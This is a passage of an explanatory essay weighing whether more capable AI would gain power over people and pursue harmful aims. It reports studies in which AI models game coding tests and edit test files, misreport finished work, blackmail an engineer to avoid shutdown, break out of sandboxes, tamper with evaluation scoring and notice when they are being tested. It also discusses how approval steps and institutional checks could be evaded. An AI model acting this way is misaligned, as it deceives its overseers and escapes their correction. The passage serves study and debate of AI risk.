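The reply is that AI systems are in Bob's position rather than Alice's. They learn from much of what people have written down. People need about 20 years to raise and educate each new expert, but a company can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it can afford, and every copy starts with everything the model learned. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from May 2026, gives the hypothetical example of a million von Neumanns working together at machine speed. Grace concedes much of this. Her best guess is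 that AI systems will be better than people both at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating.

So the objection counts against the idea that a lone machine could outwit the world, but it may make a large population of AI systems more worrying. If shared knowledge and cooperation made humans dominant, then systems that share knowledge perfectly and cooperate at high speed have these advantages to a greater degree than humans do.

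How much power greater intelligence gives depends on numbers that nobody has. Grace thinks that AI systems which together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. The systems' power also depends on how much of their thinking serves their own ends rather than their users' tasks. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a thousand copies of an agent that stops exploring too early, as one did in Kirgis and colleagues' study, would be less useful than a thousand different researchers.

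### Elephants and empires

Intelligence is also a poor predictor of which animals dominate others. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not dominated them. Humans are the only clear example of a species that dominates others through intelligence, and one example can't show whether reasoning was decisive or whether language, hands and large groups mattered as much.

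Defenders of the argument can answer that elephants have little reason to fight beetles and could not plan how to do so. Bostrom's explanation applies only to animals that can foresee what a rival will do and invent a response, and only humans can clearly do that on a large scale. This answer is reasonable, but it limits the claim to intelligence above some threshold and to rivals that the cleverer side can reach. Even humans have not got rid of rats or mosquitoes, despite trying for centuries. But the threshold offers limited reassurance about AI, because AI agents can already make plans and write the programs to carry them out.

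The third objection comes from relations between countries. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones but do not usually exterminate them, and most colonies eventually became independent. This is a good reason to doubt that a gap in ability must end in extinction. It is a weaker objection to step 3, because it accepts that the stronger side had control, often for generations. Colonised peoples could also learn their rulers' methods and use them to win independence. People might be unable to do that if the methods were beyond human understanding, though they could get other AI systems to help. And empires usually needed the work of the people they ruled, which an AI with capable robots might not. (Whether it would have any reason to harm them is a question about its aims.)

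Grace considers corporations a closer parallel. They can do things that no individual can, their goals differ from the public's, and they seek power. They cause problems, but people generally keep them under some sort of control. One likely reason is that a corporation consists of people, who can refuse an order or report a crime. This safeguard would be weaker in a company where AI agents did most of the work.

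### Capability and power

In a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the debate should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. Developers can make a model more capable on their own computers, but it becomes more powerful only when other people connect it to something, such as a bank account, a laboratory or a weapon.

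Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that an AI system can't remove many of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits are outside the system. They also think the limits ought to be there. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the central disagreement is over whether more capable models will be more powerful. People who expect superintelligence tend to assume they will, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not take that for granted and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

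In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) shows how easily a definition of intelligence can hide the difference between the two. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel adds that, by the same definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

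Anyone who defends step 3 has to choose between two meanings of intelligence. If intelligence includes success in reaching real-world goals, step 3 is nearly true by definition, but METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index do not measure intelligence in that sense. If intelligence means skill at reasoning and solving problems, both metrics measure part of it, but step 3 then needs evidence.

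Among individual people, there is only weak evidence that greater intelligence gives power over others. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a useful advantage but far from control over other people. Patel argues that leaders have power because many people accept their authority and cooperate with them, not because they are smarter than everyone else.

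Patel says that individual IQ is only modestly correlated with income, but national IQ is strongly correlated with how well countries do. Britain had many people like Trevithick, who helped it build an empire even though Trevithick himself gained little. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outwit humanity. One reader replied that thousands of nearly identical AI copies with their own goals could act as such a society, and that people might not be able to prevent or even detect what they were doing.

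*AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that powerful people do use great intelligence. They can't raise their own much, so they hire physicists. On this view, intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient. AI can get the other things power requires, since its users give it goals and it can hire people and other AI systems. The essay also suggests that technology came from intelligence.

This is right about the long run, but an AI needs money to hire people, and someone has to let it have that money. Grace points out that AI systems may have no wages, property or legal rights, in which case the profits from their work go to their owners. Those owners would then be the first people to gain power from more capable AI.

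Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is less reassuring if people hand over power to AI because it is capable. This has already begun at OpenAI, where agents do much of the research organisation's work and need access to the company's code and computers to do it. Every company has a commercial reason to give good agents more access and to drop the approval steps that slow them down. In principle, people can take that access back, but this becomes harder as the company comes to depend on the agents. Capability can therefore lead to power through a long series of human decisions that each seem sensible, without any scheming by the AI.

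### When the human partner stops helping

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI's help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true only because they choose to count every improvement in AI as an improvement in the people using it.

Chess is a test of whether humans keep up with computers. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted chess played by teams of one person and one computer. He argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computers playing alone. According to the same essay, the human had stopped adding anything by around 2013.

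Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this happened in chess, but they explain it by speed, since a computer can examine far more positions than a person can. They expect speed to give AI this kind of advantage in few important tasks. In forecasting, for example, they think much of the error comes from chance, so trained teams with simple tools already do nearly as well as anyone could. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

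*AI is Not Normal Technology* regards these predictions as already false or soon to be. It gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where human methods had levelled off at about 40% accuracy and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The limit of human methods had been easy to mistake for a natural limit. The Riemann proof later in the year fits this pattern. But neither result involved power over people, who can resist, vote or change their minds. Forecasting and persuasion are much closer to that kind of power, so results in those fields would be better evidence for step 3 than more theorems would be.

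### A model of discovery

Suppose an AI far more intelligent than people is trying to invent a new technology. It can think of ideas quickly, but it still has to find out which ones work. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) models this situation to see how much intelligence would speed up the search.

In the model, an agent tests one hypothesis at a time from a pool in which a fraction r are productive, meaning that they lead to an improvement. Intelligence is a single number, β, between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the best hypothesis in the pool. Otherwise, it picks one at random, which succeeds with probability r. The chance that a test succeeds is therefore

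π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

Every test takes the same time, whoever chooses it. To see how much faster a cleverer agent makes progress, Luuk divides its chance of success by the other agent's:

M = [β_high + (1 − β_high)r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)r]

In a field where a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, an agent with a selection skill of 0.9 succeeds in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91% of its tests, while an agent with a skill of 0.1 succeeds in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. The cleverer agent is 4.8 times as fast because it needs about 1.1 tests for each success, and the other needs 5.3.

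The cleverer agent's advantage depends on how hard the field is. If half the hypotheses are productive, it is only 1.7 times as fast, because guessing works fairly well. If one in a hundred is productive, it is 8.3 times as fast. As the productive share r approaches zero, the speed ratio M approaches 0.9/0.1, so the cleverer agent can never be more than nine times as fast.

Luuk then ran simulations in which each discovery could open up further hypotheses. The agent with a skill of 0.9 was 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast as the agent with a skill of 0.1. Raising its skill from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0 made it only 2% to 12% faster. A perfect agent needed 9.4 units of time to make every available discovery in the digital setting and 902 in the physical setting.

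He sees a dilemma for anyone who expects a superintelligent machine to gain new physical technology within days. Greater intelligence saves little time on easy discoveries. It saves a lot of time on hard ones, but even the cleverest agent has to wait for its tests. For instance, theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but experimenters did not detect it until 2012.

Luuk also added ten steps that required outside permission. In the digital setting, this cut the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. He concludes that restricting what AI systems may do and know is a better safeguard than restricting their intelligence. But the ratio overstates the effect of requiring permission. Suppose one agent needs ten hours for a job and another needs one, and both must wait four more hours for a signature. The ratio falls from 10 to 2.8, but the faster agent still finishes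 nine hours earlier. Requiring a signature is useful mainly because someone can refuse to give it.

### Cheaper tests, more laboratories and willing helpers

The ceiling is nine-fold because Luuk compared agents with skills of 0.9 and 0.1. If the weaker agent's skill were 0.001, the ceiling would be 900-fold. In his simulations, the agent with a skill of 0.9 was up to 82 times as fast as the weakest agent. Nobody has measured β for a human scientist or an AI, so the formula shows that a ceiling exists but not how high it is.

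The gap between the digital and physical settings also comes largely from an assumption. Luuk made each physical test take 100 times as long as a digital one, and a perfect agent then took about 95 times as long to finish. The assumption is plausible for many fields, but the result is not evidence for it.

In the model, intelligence affects only which hypothesis an agent tests. A real scientist also decides how to test it, and a cleverer one may find a quicker way. If the agent with a skill of 0.9 could design tests that took half as long, its 4.8-fold advantage would become 9.6-fold, which is above the supposed ceiling. It might also replace some experiments with computer simulations, or learn more from existing data. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that, except mainly in mathematics, even brilliant inferences count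 as knowledge only after someone has confirmed them. But an AI trying to build a weapon would need only a design that worked, not certainty, and better reasoning should reduce the number of failures before it found one.

An agent could also run many tests at once. Suppose the agent with a skill of 0.1 has ten laboratories and chooses a hypothesis for each independently. The chance that at least one test succeeds is 1 − 0.81^10, or about 88%, which is almost as high as the 91% that the much more skilled agent achieves with one laboratory. Resources can therefore make up for a lack of intelligence, which helps people as long as they own most of the laboratories. An AI with both high skill and many laboratories would have both advantages.

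An AI could try to get laboratories by persuading people to help. Luuk answers that well-designed institutions don't let one person hand over anything decisive. They divide authority among several people, confirm requests through a separate channel and put the most dangerous actions behind physical keys. This is sound advice, but many institutions don't follow it, and he accepts that mass attempts to persuade people could make weak institutions fail faster. He also considers the claim that every complex system has a fatal flaw that a superintelligence would find. If that were true, he says, restrictions would be futile and only the machine's aims could protect people. He doesn't think it follows from superintelligence, because the machine would also have to get the access it needed to exploit the flaw and act before anyone responded.

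Luuk accepts that some routes to power avoid the wait for experiments. On computer networks, tests run at machine speed, and an agent with stolen credentials might transfer money or reconfigure cloud systems before anyone noticed. A catastrophe might also need no new discovery if a dangerous system already existed and only weak authorisation checks protected it. So his model is mainly an argument against one scenario, in which an AI invents decisive physical technology in days or weeks.

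It does not rule out a slower version. A 4.8-fold speed-up would fit ten years of laboratory research into about two. People would have time to notice what was happening, but an AI that made discoveries at this rate for several years could still become very powerful.

### Chess with a piece missing

An AI that tried to gain power would start with less money, fewer allies and fewer rights than its human opponents. Chess players can measure how far skill makes up for a starting disadvantage by playing at odds, where the stronger player begins without one or more pieces. Volunteers have adapted the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) to play this way.

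Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost 14–2 in blitz to the chess program Leela, which started without a knight. (In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game.) He then played Leela when it started without a rook, and expected this bigger handicap to make more of a difference. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that he lost 9.5–4.5. Nakamura did draw a match of even faster games in which Leela had no queen.

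In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. In a normal game, a player that far behind would resign. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried and failed before Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a score of 20–14. Leela often played into blocked positions, where players could not see how to win without giving back some of their extra material. Human wins took more than 70 moves on average.

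People do much better against a strong chess engine when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares performance ratings in blitz and in slow games, where people had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. A performance rating is the rating that would normally produce a player's results. Leela played without a rook in both formats and moved at blitz speed even in the slow games.

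| Format | Opponents' average rating | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blitz | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| Slow | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

The extra time helped the human side by about 600 rating points. Leela still won most of the slow games, but against much weaker players. Nobody with an accuracy score below 97% beat it when it started without a rook, and some people lost with scores above 90%. Kaufman estimates that in slow games Leela would break even without a rook against a player rated about 2400, and without a knight against a strong grandmaster rated about 2600.

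One grandmaster has done better than that estimate suggests. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, a former US champion then 60 and rated 2473, beat Leela 4.5–3.5 in slow games that Leela started without a knight. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports that he won the first two games by keeping the pawns locked and symmetrical, a kind of position that engines have long handled badly. Leela could not reliably avoid such positions while a knight down.

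Practice at the specific kind of contest also mattered. In March 2024, a standard version of Leela lost 7–3 to grandmaster David Navara at knight odds. After its developers adapted it to odds games, it beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, 9.5–4.5. The standard version was far stronger than any person at ordinary chess, but it had not learned how to play against a human when starting at a disadvantage.

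These results are good evidence that greater skill can overcome a large disadvantage, especially when the other side has to decide quickly. They also show that the effect has limits. A player with only a king cannot win, however skilled, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Nobody knows whether an AI that opposed the world's governments would face a disadvantage that skill could overcome.

Chess also differs from politics in ways that could make chess results overstate or understate AI's power over people. Both players see the whole board, and the rules never change. Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself by mid-2024, but nobody can practise a coup or a trade war a billion times. People outside a chess game can also change the rules, call for help or switch the machine off. On the other hand, a chess engine that starts without a rook cannot get it back by being useful.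 If an AI agent does its job well, people may give it more money, access and authority without being asked.

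## Would a more intelligent AI have aims that harm people?

An AI with money, access and authority endangers people only if it uses these in ways people would object to. Step 4 of the argument claims that it would do so. Rapid growth in capability doesn't support this step, because capability tests measure how well a system carries out a task, not what else it might do. Defenders of step 4 usually rely on the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012.

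### Clever machines with foolish goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to achieve goals, and the same skill can serve opposite goals. If a programmer reversed the scoring in a chess engine, the engine would search just as skillfully for ways to lose.

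Language models seem similar in this respect. Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), writes in *Alignment is not solved* that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart. He found that simple training methods were very good at making Claude behave better, and he expects them to work just as well at making it behave worse.

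The orthogonality thesis implies only that harmful aims are possible, and it would still be true if every superintelligent machine turned out to be kind. It does rule out the reassuring idea that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be too clever to want anything stupid or cruel. But step 4 also requires a reason to think harmful aims are likely.

### Would a wiser machine be kinder?

Some people think greater intelligence would bring better moral judgement. If some moral claims are true, a machine that reasons better than people about mathematics might also reason better about ethics, and then act on its conclusions. Chalmers noted that this depends on an old philosophical dispute. Followers of Kant tie morality to reason, so they can expect a supremely rational machine to be moral. Followers of Hume think reason can help agents get what they want but can't determine their basic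 desires.

An AI could know what is right and still not do it, which is the weak point in the optimistic view. Con artists, for example, may understand honesty perfectly well. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 rationalised fixing prices in a business test, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. One case can't settle what a far wiser machine would do, but it shows that a model's stated moral views may not control its actions. Even a machine with better ethics than ours might not side with us, for example if it gave much more weight to the interests of farm animals than most people do.

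A more modest version of the objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that more capable models should learn human values more accurately, because the human writing they learn from is full of information about what people value. Some writers call human values fragile, because leaving out one component, such as the dislike of boredom, could produce a terrible future. Grace compares learning values to learning what faces look like. She points out that a face without a nose also looks terrible, but image generators trained on many faces hardly ever leave out the nose. She adds that people's values differ from one another's, so an AI's values could differ somewhat from yours without causing a catastrophe. Nobody knows how large a difference would be safe.

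Grace also describes a case in which this reassurance fails. Training might produce a system that learns human values very accurately but doesn't adopt them. It would understand what its developers want and pretend to want it too, until it was free to pursue something else.

### The same means to many ends

The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to show why harmful behaviour is likely. It holds that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so very different agents would tend to pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives Bostrom's list of these aims: self-preservation, protecting one's current goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and more resources.

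On this view, an AI could harm people without hating them. A machine whose only goal was to prove theorems could use every computer on Earth, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on a world of red cubes, but they would still compete for energy if there weren't enough for both projects.

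How much an agent gains from power depends on how much its goal requires and for how long. A robot that wants one cup of coffee on a desk by ten o'clock has a reason to keep running until ten, but little use for extra power stations. A robot that wants as much coffee as possible, forever, could always use more of them. Even the first robot might become a nuisance if it tried to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by any means. The thesis therefore applies most clearly to agents that pursue a goal persistently in many different situations, and whose goals have no natural stopping point.

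### Counting outcomes

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals and measure it by how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals.

A small example shows how the argument works. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose any one of n other outcomes. Give each outcome a random value between 0 and 1. Every outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the agent does best by staying on is

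n / (n + 1)

If an agent can reach three outcomes by staying on, 75% of randomly chosen goals favour staying on, and with 99 outcomes the share rises to 99%. Staying on is usually better simply because it leaves more options open, not because anyone gave the agent a wish to survive.

But nobody chooses an AI's goals at random. If training added 1 to the value of shutting down on request, every agent in this example would shut down, however many other outcomes it could reach. The theorem's implications for real systems therefore depend on which goals training tends to produce, which the theorem does not address.

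The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects, in *The Veto Variable*'s summary, that even random desires would only bias an agent towards certain choices, not guarantee them. He found biases towards keeping options open and preserving one's desires, but none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. *The Veto Variable* replies that people's power to override an agent is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal, so the argument doesn't need random goals. It also concedes that no one can predict what the agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

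Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences, including Turner's theorems, establishes a version of the thesis strong enough to support fears of catastrophe. Power could be useful to an AI system without the system trying to seize it, just as almost every business would benefit from more money but few try to overthrow the government to get it. Step 4 holds only if AI systems want power so much that they would take it from people, despite the risks and whatever else they have learned to value.

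*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a qualified version of the thesis. An agent often can't rank its options by power. A seat in parliament and a large fortune are useful for different things, so the thesis does not predict which one an ambitious agent would choose. It predicts much more when one of the options is absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would help with almost any goal. So the thesis may say little about today's agents and more about the far more capable systems that worry Bostrom. (Whether any AI could get that much power is a separate question.)

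### Drives and goals

In a 2019 article, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals that competed for survival. They argued that AI did not evolve this way, so it has no such drive unless someone builds it in.

LeCun's point is a good answer to people who expect AI to crave power simply because clever humans sometimes do. The usual reply is that instrumental convergence doesn't require a drive to dominate. Russell's coffee robot would avoid being switched off only because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off. This reply is sound only if the machine reasons from its goal to whatever means would serve it.

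AI can also pick up human drives without evolving. Models learn from writing that includes a great deal of fiction about machines that fight for their own survival. Anthropic studied why its models blackmailed people in tests and found that this kind of material was probably an important cause.

Grace's objection concerns the phrase "goal-directed". In the strict sense, a goal-directed system always does whatever would best satisfy one consistent set of preferences, so it would have a reason to control anything that affected its goal. In a looser sense, a system is goal-directed if it tends to bring about some result. A thermostat does this, and so would a household robot built from a vast number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". Grace thinks such a robot could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do it.

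Companies want AI that can carry out large projects without constant instructions, which pushes developers towards building strict maximisers. But Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who will do anything to help the company succeed. If strict maximisers are as dangerous as critics believe, customers also have a reason not to buy them. Nobody has measured how strong either pressure is, or how goal-directed a system must be before it becomes dangerous.

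Grace wrote this in 2022, when chatbots and image generators were the main examples of AI. AI agents now work on projects for days, so her picture of an economy with few systems that pursue goals looks dated. But an agent that works persistently on an assigned task may have no goals beyond it.

### Aims learned from flawed rewards

Most of the evidence about unintended aims concerns reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. A model learns to cheat if cheating earns a high score during reinforcement learning.

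Models can then carry the habit of cheating into other work. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested small models that had learned to cheat in one training task. On a separate set of harder programming problems, the models cheated in 10% to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

Faulty tests also encourage cheating, because an agent can't honestly get a high score on a test that is impossible to pass. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them. Nine of the problems were faulty, mostly because the tests rejected some valid answers. Three commercial agents wrote the expected answers directly into their programs on between 22% and 44% of the faulty problems, but on about 2% or fewer of the others. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference is large.

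Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that models are pursuing something like appearing to succeed at their tasks. It describes this as a jumble of motives that happened to do well in training, rather than one coherent goal or a deliberate plan to sabotage people. It still predicts that this kind of misalignment will end in catastrophe if nobody fixes it.

Training models on longer projects could make the problem worse. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* raises a concern about training that rewards models for results they achieve in the world over long periods. Resources and influence would help with many such tasks, so the training might select for models that seek them. The essay cites an earlier estimate of a 20% to 25% chance that this would be catastrophic. In this case, instrumental convergence affects what training rewards, so a model could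 come to seek resources and influence without first reasoning that they are useful.

### Does misbehaviour grow with capability?

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison of recent models in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They collected 3,810 successful attempts at benchmark tasks and used language models to judge whether each was legitimate. They counted an attempt as a violation only if the record showed how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating was relevant to its grade. These are the results on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. A task counts as a violation if the model cheated in any of its successful attempts.

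| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Each company's second model was more capable than its first and cheated more, but its latest model cheated less. Some of Anthropic's drop comes from comparing different tasks, but Fable 5 still cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that both it and Fable 5.1 passed. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those, so the newer model seems to have failed tasks that its predecessor passed by cheating.

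The study can't show why the rates changed, because Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the internet or to past versions of the code, which often contained the answers. The pattern also varied between benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 cheated on 3% of tasks and Fable 5 on 1.5%.

Other studies give some reasons to expect less cheating from more capable models. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' performance on visible and hidden tests. Strong and weak models both did well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones did much better on the hidden tests because they were better at working out what the user wanted. Even they did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, though. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks and never cheated, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had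 the highest cheating rate, at 13.9%. Yet Anthropic's later Fable 5 cheated on most of the tasks it passed in Luo and colleagues' comparison, so a zero cheating rate on one test doesn't mean that a company has solved the problem.

A fixed test can also make progress look better than it is, because a model gains little by cheating on problems it can easily solve. Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer and more capable reasoning models cheated less, though they found no clear trend over time across all developers. They warn that cheating may have moved to harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this suspicion. Most of the five models it tested in text-based games cheated more as the games got harder.

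Anthropic's own tests also show large differences between versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing software. A model could complete most of them only by breaking out. Claude Mythos 5 used something from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

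Models have improved on broader assessments, though not with every release. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 slightly behind its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Opus 5 then did better than any earlier Claude model on Anthropic's automated audit, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5.

These improvements seem to come from newer training rather than greater intelligence. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the start of a misaligned course of action and measured how often they declined to continue it. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, declined about 58% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 92%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is larger than the new Haiku but was released slightly earlier, declined about 76% of the time. Release date predicted the results better than size did. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*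 (2026) found a similar pattern in questionnaire-style tests of undesirable tendencies such as flattery. The newer generation scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons, but smaller updates within a generation made no consistent difference.

These results fit the orthogonality thesis. The larger Sonnet did no better than the smaller Haiku, as it should have if intelligence produced good behaviour by itself. GPT-6 Astra also didn't cheat more than GPT-5.6 Sol, as we would expect if intelligence produced bad behaviour. So far, what developers reward and teach appears to matter more than how intelligent the model is.

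### Teaching a model why

In 2025, Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and models from several developers did so. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of trials, but no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this behavior came from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, rather than from flawed rewards. Later safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so it did not cover situations where the model could act for itself. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in a story would. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in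 the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then tried several remedies and measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its values and ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

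They got the same improvement from a much smaller and very different set of examples, in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. The advice followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories were about blackmail.

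This is good evidence that training on stated values can change behaviour in situations the training did not cover. It also shows that a good test score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero partly because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like those in the test. It still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

### Plans and accidents

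The classic fear is of an AI that pursues the wrong goal consistently and well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in that way or just behave erratically. They ran each model many times on the same task and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Suppose a machine is meant to keep a room at 20°C. If it always heats the room to 23°C, the squared error is 9, all from bias. If it heats the room to 17°C half the time and 23°C the other half, the average squared error is still 9, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first machine and 1 for the second.

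Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

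That conclusion goes well beyond the data. A model that guesses at a physics question will give different wrong answers, but this is little evidence of whether it has stable aims. The study also covers only models from 2025 or earlier. And an erratic system can still do serious damage if it controls something important. The study is most useful for showing that misalignment and unreliability can produce equally large errors, so we can't tell them apart by counting failures.

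Evidence from real use suggests that AI agents' misbehaviour falls somewhere between a grand plan and random error. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. METR and Redwood Research also studied agents that had broken into an outside platform during an evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring.

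Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security exercises. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, but it did find that they acted recklessly and tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

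These cases are a limited form of instrumental convergence. The agents sought access or information because it would help with a task, and they ignored other people's interests to get it. Nothing suggests that they sought power for later use. An agent with the same aims but a longer task and more ability could do much more harm in the same way.

### What tests can say about stronger systems

Laboratory tests show fairly well how current models behave in the situations tested. But even if a model behaves well in all of 3,000 independent trials, its developers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate in those conditions is below about one in a thousand. The conditions matter more than the number of trials. Anthropic's checks before release missed how severe the misalignment revealed by the security incidents was, because it had never tested an exercise with the same combination of features.

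More capable models may also recognise tests more often. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Some of the fall in sandbox escapes might therefore be due to the models recognising tests better rather than having better aims. Leike reports that the effect was fairly small in Claude Opus 4.5, but that was a much weaker model.

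It is almost impossible to test in advance how an AI would behave if it had a real chance of near-absolute power. If the qualified defence of instrumental convergence is right, that is when the incentive to seek power is clearest. No current model has had that chance, and testers would find it hard to simulate convincingly for a machine cleverer than they are. An AI's good behaviour when rebellion would fail is only weak evidence that it would behave well if rebellion would succeed.

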